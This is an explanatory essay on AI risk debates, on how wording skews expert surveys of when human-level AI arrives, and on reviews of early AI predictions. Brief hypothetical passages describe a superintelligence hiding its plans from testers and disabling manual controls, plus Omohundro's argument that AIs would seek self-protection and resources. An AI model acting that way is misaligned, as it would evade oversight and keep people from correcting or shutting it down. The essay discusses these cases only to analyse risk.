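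This gives presentists and futurists a shared opponent, which may help them build a coalition, but it doesn't help a foundation choose between two applicants who both want to benefit society when it can fund only one.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh call the divide a mistake because the two sets of issues are connected in many ways. For example, Kasirzadeh notes that researchers first wanted interpretable models because of social risks such as bias, and that people worried about extinction now study the inner workings of models too. *Bridging the gap* borrows from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure without agreeing on why. Something like this was possible during the dispute over the pause letter, since Gebru and her co-authors supported the letter's call for watermarking.

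Prunkl and Whittlestone go further in criticizing the labels. They think "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they might be. Each is a matter of degree, and the answer to one doesn't determine the others. For instance, AI that companies already use could change what people expect to keep private, and the change could last for generations. That would be a distant effect of a present system, which neither label describes well. Prunkl and Whittlestone mostly work on problems of this kind, partly because other researchers neglect them.

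Their scheme makes it easier to see what people disagree about, but it doesn't show who is right. It has become more useful since 2020, when "advanced AI" and "far in the future" usually meant the same thing. If forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 are right, "long-term" is a poor name for the most extreme risks, which could arrive within the term of a government already in office.

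### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh offers presentists an argument based on the futurists' own concern, extinction risk. Most discussions of extinction risk assume a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence does something abrupt and irreversible. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller AI-related disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a further shock causes a collapse from which civilisation doesn't recover.

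Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals can launch attacks from huge numbers of insecure household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't work together because nobody trusts what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

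Disruptions can become more dangerous without any one of them getting worse, simply because they overlap. Suppose serious disruptions happen independently and each takes six months to repair. If they strike r times a year, the average number under way at any moment is m = r/2, and the chance that at least three are under way is

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

The chance of a triple crisis is about 1.4% at one disruption a year and about 32% at four, or about 22 times as high. The real increase could be larger, because a country dealing with two crises will probably take longer to recover from a third.

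The argument is weakest at its last step, from crisis to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic did show that trouble in one region can quickly affect everyone, but most economies then recovered, so it is poor evidence that a global crisis would be permanent. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis that is easier to believe, in which harms add up to a catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

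A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh, who thinks this complexity makes the model more realistic, calls for monitoring and simulations but does not say which warning signs would show that society was near a threshold. Anyone who rejects superintelligence forecasts as speculative should probably have similar doubts about this scenario.

The argument also supports only some presentist priorities. If the aim is to prevent collapse, a weakness in the banking system matters much more than a biased hiring program, even if the program ruins more careers this year. The scenario also depends on AI that can run its own attacks and replace a large share of the workforce, which is well beyond what a narrow system, such as one that reads X-rays, can do.

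### A power grid that fails

Suppose a power company uses a narrow AI system to manage ten transmission lines, each of which can safely carry 100 units. Engineers used to load each line with 85 units, so that if one failed, the other nine would carry about 94 each, which is within their limit. To cut costs, the AI system closes an expensive line elsewhere and loads these ten with 95 units each. For two years customers pay less and nothing goes wrong. Then a storm brings down one line. The other nine must each carry about 106 units, so they shut down too, and millions of people lose power. A trading program can cause a similar cascade if one mistaken sale prompts other programs to sell.

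Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions show how badly this case fits the usual division:

| Harm | AI involved | When the harm comes | How certain it is | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest | Present | Now | Documented | One person at a time |
| Grid failure | Present | Any day | Known mechanism, unknown date | Millions of people |
| Lasting loss of privacy | Present | Over decades | Uncertain | Whole societies |
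| Takeover by a superintelligence | Far more advanced | Disputed | Very uncertain | Everyone |

The grid failure involves a narrow system already in use, so a presentist should want to prevent it. It is also a small example of what futurists fear, because the system did exactly what its owners asked and removed a protection they had forgotten to mention. Both sides would presumably support independent testing, a required safety margin and a way for engineers to take over. The AAAI panel's call for research on verifying complex systems also covers this kind of failure, even though most of the panel doubted that people would ever lose control of AI on a large scale.

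The overlap between the two problems ends when a system has reasons to resist correction. The grid software has none, so after the blackout engineers can switch it off, restore the power, find the mistake and put the load back to 85 units. A superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes might hide its plan from the testers and disable the manual controls before anyone needed them. Better inspection of grid software would protect a lot of people from blackouts but do little to solve that problem.

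## How far survey dates depend on the wording of the question

A survey date is most informative when respondents had a view before they were asked. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that many AI researchers had no settled date in mind. In 2023 their median date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

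AI Impacts randomly gave each person one question or the other, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But random groups from the same population should hold roughly the same views. The 2016 answers have a similar problem. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 40 years, while those asked about individual jobs expected a 50% chance that AI could replace an AI researcher in 50 years, even though HLMI would include the ability to do AI research.

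### Why jobs get later dates than tasks

AI Impacts meant the two questions as two ways of getting the same forecast. Its questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) labels a block of job questions "HLMI via jobs". In *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a former AI Impacts employee considers the possible explanations for the gap and finds none fully satisfactory.

The former employee's best guess is that people understand "task" too narrowly. Before the HLMI question, respondents dated a few tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. They expected AI to manage all but six of these within ten years. The FAOL group instead dated four jobs, and two of them, surgeon and AI researcher, got later dates than anything on the task list. If people treated the examples as typical, "every task" may have meant "everything like folding laundry".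 This would be easy to check, since AI Impacts has published its data and respondents got their tasks at random. If the explanation is right, people who got harder tasks should have given later dates for HLMI.

Some respondents may also have counted only mental work as tasks, but that seems less likely because the list included folding laundry, assembling LEGO and wiring a house. It would also mean that robots need another half-century or more to match human hands, even with very capable AI helping to design them.

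The order of the questions probably matters too. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that, just before the FAOL question, respondents had to name a job likely to be among the last to become automatable and say when that would happen. They therefore reached the FAOL question with the hardest job they could think of in mind. In 2016 the median wait for a 50% chance was 100 years for that job and 90 years for all jobs. (Even this pair is slightly inconsistent, since all jobs can't be automatable before one of them is.)

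The two answers also move together. After Grace and colleagues trimmed the extreme answers, the average date for the last job moved about 32 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the one for FAOL about 38. The trimmed average for HLMI moved only 12 years. In 2023, the jobs respondents most often named as the last were in their own field, computing and mathematics.

This is good evidence that the FAOL date depends on the last-job question, but it doesn't show that the order alone causes the gap, since AI Impacts changed the wording and the preceding questions together. To separate the two effects, it would have to ask some people about FAOL without mentioning any particular job first. Even if the order is responsible, the later date could still be the better one, because those respondents had thought about some real jobs before answering.

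A third possibility is that "full automation of labour" makes people picture an economy in which companies have already replaced their staff, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The forecasts for individual jobs count against this. Those questions used the same definition, and in 2016 the median forecasts were 10 years for truck drivers and 13.5 for shop assistants, which seems too short for every shop in the world to replace its staff. If respondents did confuse feasibility with adoption, they must have done so only on the FAOL question.

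Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but this can't explain much of the gap. The FAOL curve is at about 17% in 2047, when HLMI reaches 50%. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to put the chance that a catastrophe stops AI research by 2047 at about two in three (1 − 17/50 = 66%). The catastrophe would also have to be far worse than COVID-19, which didn't delay AI by decades.

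AI Impacts has a third estimate, based on asking people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how far the area had come towards human-level performance in that time. If an area had covered 40% of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another 15 at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for FAOL. This is only weak evidence for the earlier date, because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level while much else remains unsolved.

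Most people who cite the survey don't mention that its two questions gave conflicting dates. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts checked 20 academic works that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL), and six of those gave only the HLMI date. Readers of those six would think researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task by mid-century, even though an equally careful question to the same population gave a date in the next century.

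### Asking for a year or for a probability

The answers also depend on whether AI Impacts asked for years (the fixed-probabilities format) or for chances (the fixed-years format). These were the median answers in 2023:

| Question | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance at the longest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
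| FAOL | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

The longest range differs because of a typing error in the 2016 survey, which AI Impacts has kept so that the rounds stay comparable.

Respondents asked when HLMI would reach a given probability thought it had an even chance of arriving within 20 years. When the question instead fixed the years and asked for the probability, respondents gave a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. In the combined forecasts, this fixed-years format doubled the wait from 17 years to 34. The difference has appeared in every survey round, for nearly every milestone, and AI Impacts also found it when it asked online workers who were not AI experts.

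Part of the reason may be that someone asked for the chance within ten years can answer 0%, whereas someone asked when the chance will reach 10% will usually name a year. Neither format is clearly better. The 17-year difference between the formats is larger than the 13-year jump between 2022 and 2023 that attracted much attention. That jump is still real, because AI Impacts used both formats in both surveys.

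### From three answers to one curve

To combine the two formats, AI Impacts first has to turn each person's three answers into a full curve. Take a respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. If F(t) is the chance it gives for arrival within t years, AI Impacts picks the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

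(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)²

A shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 give chances of 10%, 50% and 88%, close to this person's answers. AI Impacts then averages everyone's chances for each year.

It averages probabilities rather than years because answers of "never", recorded as 100 million years, would distort an average of years. With those answers included, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years.

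Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the curves fit people's answers extremely poorly. A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always match three answers, and the method often matched two and missed the third. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance by a certain year, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Yet Adamczewski's more flexible curves barely changed the combined forecast, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

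The type of average matters much more. Here are five invented respondents:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of FAOL by 2060 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 60% | 90% | 32% | 5% |
| Chance of FAOL by 2200 | 20% | 85% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 80% | 95% |

A few confident respondents raise the mean for the early years, and a few doubters lower it for the later years. The actual answers follow this pattern. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents put the chance of FAOL near zero and many others put it near 100%, so few gave an answer close to the mean.

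Some statisticians prefer a third method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric one is 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, while the geometric one falls to 1%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method because many respondents answered 0%, and a single answer of 0% makes the group's result 0%.

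Adamczewski's preferred version uses the median and the flexible curves, and pools the answers on tasks and jobs with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL median differs slightly from the published 2116.) The far end of these curves, including the year 2843, means little because the fixed-years respondents gave no estimates for dates after 2073, and the curve supplied the rest. The curve also assumes that FAOL will certainly happen eventually, which some of these respondents may not believe.

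Pooling the questions stops people from picking whichever date suits them. But 2073 isn't an answer to either question, and anyone who sees only that number won't learn that the wording matters. Adamczewski acknowledges that "purists" might call expert opinion on this "undefined or unstable". I think they have a point, and that it is more honest to report the two dates separately.

### A share reported as a probability

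A survey team can report its results as if it had asked a different question. In its first LEAP survey, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert said 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

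Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 80% of colleagues to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The panelist's expected share is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 21.5%, more than double the 10% chance they give it.

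The institute asked what the panel would say because nobody can objectively settle in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count the panelists' votes and score the forecasts. It still accepted the criticism and changed the text, and *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert predicts "23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress was rapid. One of the institute's researchers thought the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, which is fair, since this was one of 18 questions.

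Correcting the report does not fix the answers already collected. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, and if the institute's own staff confused a share with a probability, other panelists probably did too. How many panelists read the question each way cannot now be determined.

The same readers complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that load dishwashers and AI that handles half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. Panelists could not choose a scenario with less progress. The institute replied that the phrase "best matching" covers slower worlds, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Calling it "slow" could still have influenced panelists' idea of normal progress, and the survey had no second version to test this.

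### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The largest known wording effect in this field comes from the institute's earlier research on existential risk, published in 2023. The institute asked college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When the institute first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues report that estimates of the risk from AI differed by nearly as much.

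This result is a problem for AI Impacts, whose median respondent also gave a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% would probably type 0% or 1% rather than 5%. It also points out that many respondents gave 10% or more, and that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers than those who hadn't. The last argument is weak, because worry may be the reason they thought about it. Its stronger points are that only one study has found the effect and that nobody knows which of the two answers is more reliable.

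The study also added the examples and replaced the percentage at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered. For dates, the effect should be smaller around the median, since people are used to thinking about even chances, but it could matter a good deal for the early years. In 2016 the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, while the median chance of FAOL was 0.01%. A government deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely early arrival needs estimates of small probabilities, which are the ones people are worst at putting numbers on.

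### Who replies

The respondents may also be unrepresentative of the field, since 85% of researchers didn't answer the 2023 survey. If those researchers would have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047, compared with the respondents' 50%, the field's average would be 41.5%, and its 50% date would be perhaps a decade later.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link to people's forecasts, but the shortage of industry researchers is still a concern because staff at leading companies see new models before anyone else.

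To test whether payment raised the response rate, AI Impacts also offered $50 to 5% of the people on its list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied so much more often that AI Impacts decided to pay everyone. Paying people should bring in those who don't care much about the topic.

Some critics suspect that respondents recognised the organisers' links to the AI safety movement. In 2022 AI Impacts sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI, and some with none. The first mailings got response rates of 8–9% whichever logo they carried, though AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment. People could still leave after seeing the first few questions, and about 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. AI Impacts admits it could do more, for instance by paying some people far more than $50 and checking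 whether their answers differ.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. AI Impacts takes this as evidence, probably rightly, that the survey did not mainly attract people with an ideological interest in the future of AI. It also means that most respondents were estimating a date for an event they hadn't thought about very much, which would help explain why the wording changes their answers so easily. Participation bias can't explain the wording effects, because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random among the people who replied.

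### What the wording doesn't change

Forecasts for both HLMI and FAOL moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even in the fixed-years format, which produces later dates, the expected wait for HLMI in 2023 was shorter than in the combined 2022 forecast. But the HLMI forecast moved thirteen years earlier, while forecasts for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys, which are steps towards HLMI, moved only one year on average, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

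Respondents disagree widely under every wording. The middle 70% of them put the chance of HLMI within 20 years anywhere from 4% to 75%, and the chance of FAOL within 50 years anywhere from 0% to 60%. LEAP's experts disagree just as widely about narrower questions. In 2025 a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. Across all its questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

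AI researchers don't seem to realise how far apart they are on when HLMI will arrive. When asked in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this, 44% of those who answered said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

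## What reviews of predictions made before 2015 found

Many people distrust AI forecasts because of a handful of predictions from the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers have since reviewed those predictions, and a larger collection that runs up to 2012, to see how bad they were and whether we can learn anything from them about today's forecasts.

### The predictions that gave the field its reputation

In November 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The first entries in this table are their four predictions for the next ten years.

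| Prediction | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late |
| A computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Came true, up to 59 years late |
| Critics accept a computer's music as having real aesthetic value | 1967 | No clear date |
| Most theories in psychology are computer programs, or statements about them | 1967 | Still false |
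| Machines can do any work a man can (Simon alone) | 1980 | Still false |
| A machine has the general intelligence of an average person (attributed to Marvin Minsky) | 1978 | Missed by decades |

When the theorem forecast came true depends on what counts as important. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 certainly counts, but a lesser result might have qualified earlier. The music forecast is even harder to score, since the result depends on which critics one asks. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many other old forecasts were also too vague to judge, and that few forecasters had said how confident they were.

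Psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised Simon's talk at the time, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein. A chess player quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembered laughing at the chess forecast "because I knew too much about chess".

Simon's best-known prediction comes from a 1960 essay, though people often date it to 1965. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep plenty of jobs, such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does ten times as much filing per hour as a person but only twice as much digging. It is better at both, but its advantage is larger in filing, so its owner gets more done by using it to file and leaving the digging to people. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive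 Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, admires the essay for this account of how people and machines would divide the work.

Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI requires machines to do everything more cheaply than people, which Simon clearly didn't expect. But he did wrongly predict that machines would be technically able to do any job by 1980.

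In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. This may be the worst prediction of the period, but Minsky denied making it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt the article. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months on its own when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

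Minsky was still too optimistic in print, writing in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful but also wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, or until about 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect to arrive around 1994, give or take ten years.

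### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled the database for the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, by searching the literature.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, the 50% year if someone gave probabilities, and the median expert's answer if the source reported a group. If someone dated only a weaker AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. AI Impacts later pointed out that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but this method can put them 50 years apart.

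The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The one pattern was that 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. An even spread over the next fifty years would have put about 19 in a ten-year band. A popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the work sound important but far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it.

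Forecasters could keep predicting AI in twenty years without being biased, however. If AI had the same chance of arriving every year, with a median wait of 20 years, someone who had already waited 20 years should still expect to wait another 20. But under that assumption, AI had only a one-in-eight chance of not arriving in 60 years, so as the wait grew that long, forecasters who kept saying "twenty years" should have suspected that their estimate of the yearly chance was too high.

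Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. The re-examination in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found almost no correlation between people's age and how far away they thought AI was (r = −0.017). Any hope of living to see AI doesn't seem to determine the dates people predict.

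Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and they had looked about as far ahead as the other predictions did. Armstrong and Sotala inferred from this that newer predictions probably suffered from the same biases. That inference seems hasty, because most of the other predictions had not yet come due. The median of Armstrong's 95 dates was 2030, which looks much more plausible in December 2026 than it did in 2012.

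### The mistake about experts

The study's most striking conclusion, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace discovered the error and reported it in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the finding. Their database had no column for whether someone was an expert. They had used one that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", which could mean an expert's unexplained hunch or a layperson quoting experts.

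As a result, Darrach, the journalist who reported the Minsky quotation, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Ray Kurzweil, Good and several others were in both groups because they had made more than one prediction. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about expertise.

AI Impacts regrouped the predictors by what they worked on. It also removed duplicates, surveys and entries that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing predictions, which reduced the total from 95 to 65. The first two columns of figures below come from Armstrong's reanalysis, which Grace published, and the last comes from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

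| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI over 75 years away | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups' predictions differed by decades. The samples are tiny, with only six futurists and six people in the "everyone else" row for the last column, but the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers fits what Müller and Bostrom found when they polled similar groups in 2012 and 2013.

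We can't tell from the gap who is right. AGI researchers may know something that others don't, or optimists may be more likely to become AGI researchers, as at the AI companies. Suppose ten students honestly guess that AGI is 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years away, and only those who guess 40 or less decide to work on it. Their average guess is 25 years, while the average for all ten is 55.

AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. MIRI suspected that the database was also biased toward early dates, because people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to say so in public.

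### Five famous cases

Counting dates says little about why a prediction failed, or whether anyone could have known at the time. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases in detail. (They wrote before Grace found the spreadsheet error, so they repeat the claim about experts.)

Armstrong and colleagues started with the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. It said that ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think this claim deserved to be taken seriously, though it sounds absurd now. The organisers, who included Minsky, the information theorist Claude Shannon and the designer of the IBM 701 computer, had broken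 the problem into parts and had a record of solving hard technical problems.

Early forecasters wrongly assumed that tasks people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, would be easy for machines too. Computers could already do arithmetic that only very skilled people could manage, so forecasters saw no reason why English would be harder. It took more than sixty years to build machines that handle ordinary language well.

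The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made much better predictions despite far weaker credentials. In a 1965 report for RAND, he compared AI research to alchemy and predicted that optimism would fade as early successes gave way to unexpected difficulties. He also foresaw that the ambiguity of language and the importance of context would cause serious trouble. Muehlhauser expected the report to be unimpressive, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

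Dreyfus then went too far by concluding that researchers could do nothing "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent" and should think about non-digital machines in the long run. Today's AI runs on digital computers. Muehlhauser defends him a little, because Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time.

John Searle's Chinese room argument is an odd choice for a study of predictions, because it isn't a prediction. In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions that let him answer messages in Chinese without understanding them. He argued that a computer could likewise behave exactly like a person and understand nothing, so his argument puts no limit on what AI can do.

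Armstrong and colleagues still extracted three predictions from Searle's surrounding remarks:

- Philosophical progress on the difference between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- Programs that manipulate labelled symbols, the main approach in 1980, will not succeed.
- A project that builds AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does.

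They counted the first two as correct because researchers had moved away from symbolic programs. That is good evidence for the prediction about symbolic programs but weaker evidence for the one about philosophy, since the methods that replaced them mostly learn from data and draw little on philosophers' work. They thought it was too early to judge the third. Today's leading models run on ordinary chips, which counts against it, although their neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain.

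The best data is on Kurzweil's predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, allowing two extra years for each prediction to come true. They judged 43% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false, and the rest impossible to classify. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the statements were quite specific, but it's hard to tell how good the result is without a second forecaster to compare him with. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of exponential growth in computing deserves more trust than his judgement, since he doesn't seem to learn much from his misses.

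The last case was Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that an AI could develop these drives, but thought Omohundro needed further assumptions to show that most AIs would.

### How to judge a prediction

Much of the advice from Armstrong and colleagues is to identify what a prediction assumes. For example, the claim that human-level AI will arrive once computers are as powerful as the brain assumes that only hardware is missing. They call this kind of progress "grind", meaning that enough money and work will achieve it, and they think people can forecast it fairly well. If AI also needs new ideas, the date is much harder to predict.

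Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Nobody knew how to estimate when someone would succeed. In 2025, a year before the AI-assisted proof, LEAP's experts still disagreed widely about problems like this one. AI can evidently help with problems that need insight, but it hasn't made it easier to predict when those insights will come.

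They suggest testing forecasts that extend a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would probably have survived most changes that left a market economy in place. Kurzweil's broader law, which also covers the evolution of life, does badly because one more meteor impact could have shifted its dates by millions of years.

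They also recommend relying on models over gut feeling, and on forecasters who have a good record and make falsifiable predictions. To judge an outsider's argument, they suggest imagining that someone else wrote it, such as Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and checking whether it still seems as convincing. These tests are useful but weak. The Dartmouth proposal would have passed most of them in 1955, and many sensible readers would have ignored Dreyfus in 1965.

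### Were the early researchers all overconfident?

Muehlhauser concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Shannon, probably the most respected scientist at Dartmouth, said in 1961 that translating languages and recognizing patterns might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components share each function. This describes a neural network fairly well. Two years later he thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

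Not everyone accepted the optimistic forecasts. At the 1961 discussion, John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's general picture of computers was "almost completely false". Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". In Michie's 1972 poll, the most common answer for when human-level AI would arrive was more than 50 years away.

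After about 1973, most researchers stopped talking about human-level AI as something they might soon build. The boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, narrow programs that applied specialists' rules to jobs such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser counts only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992 in the MIRI database, all based on trends in computing power. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn each other about hype.

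The data support part of the usual story. AI Impacts found that all six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which had a 1 in 64 probability of happening by chance. But six is a very small sample, and most early papers gave no date. The researchers who wrote them may have been sceptics, or may have privately agreed with Simon and seen no reason to write it down.

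The later predictions aren't a broad sample either. Of the 65 in the cleaned database, 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who got to know each other in the 1990s, and 23 from one person's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser therefore warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

### "Experts were wrong before, so ignore them now"

People often cite this history to dismiss the latest forecasts, but that is fair only if the people who missed their deadlines were typical of experts and today's experts are making the same mistake. Simon, Newell and Minsky knew each other and shared many assumptions, so their misses are closer to one error than to three. Today's forecasters also have evidence that nobody had in 1960, including software that can do a week of a programmer's work.

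Ignoring experts is also different from believing the opposite of what they say. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI has a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years, then hears experts predict that it will. If experts are equally likely to make that prediction whether it's true or false, the estimate should stay at 30%. If they make it 60% of the time when it's true and 40% of the time when it's false, the estimate should rise to 39%. It should fall only if experts are more likely to make that prediction when it's false than when it's true.

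We can't tell from the old predictions which of these is right. They show how often people said "soon" when AI was not about to arrive, but nobody has yet seen what experts say in the twenty years before it does. The record does justify much wider uncertainty, as Armstrong and Sotala recommended, and very little trust in a date given without an argument.

### Why building AI doesn't teach people to date it

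There is a better reason for doubting AI researchers' dates than Simon's mistakes. The psychologist James Shanteau found that how well experts judge depends mainly on the task. Armstrong and Sotala used his list of favourable conditions to assess AI forecasting, and it did badly on nearly all of them. The same researcher can face very different conditions when building AI and when predicting it:

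| Condition that helps experts | Building an AI system | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Tests show within days or weeks whether an idea works | None for decades |
| Repetition | Many experiments a year | A single event |
| Agreement on what they are judging | Shared benchmarks | Disputed definitions |
| A problem that splits into parts | Usually | Only if the forecaster takes the trouble |

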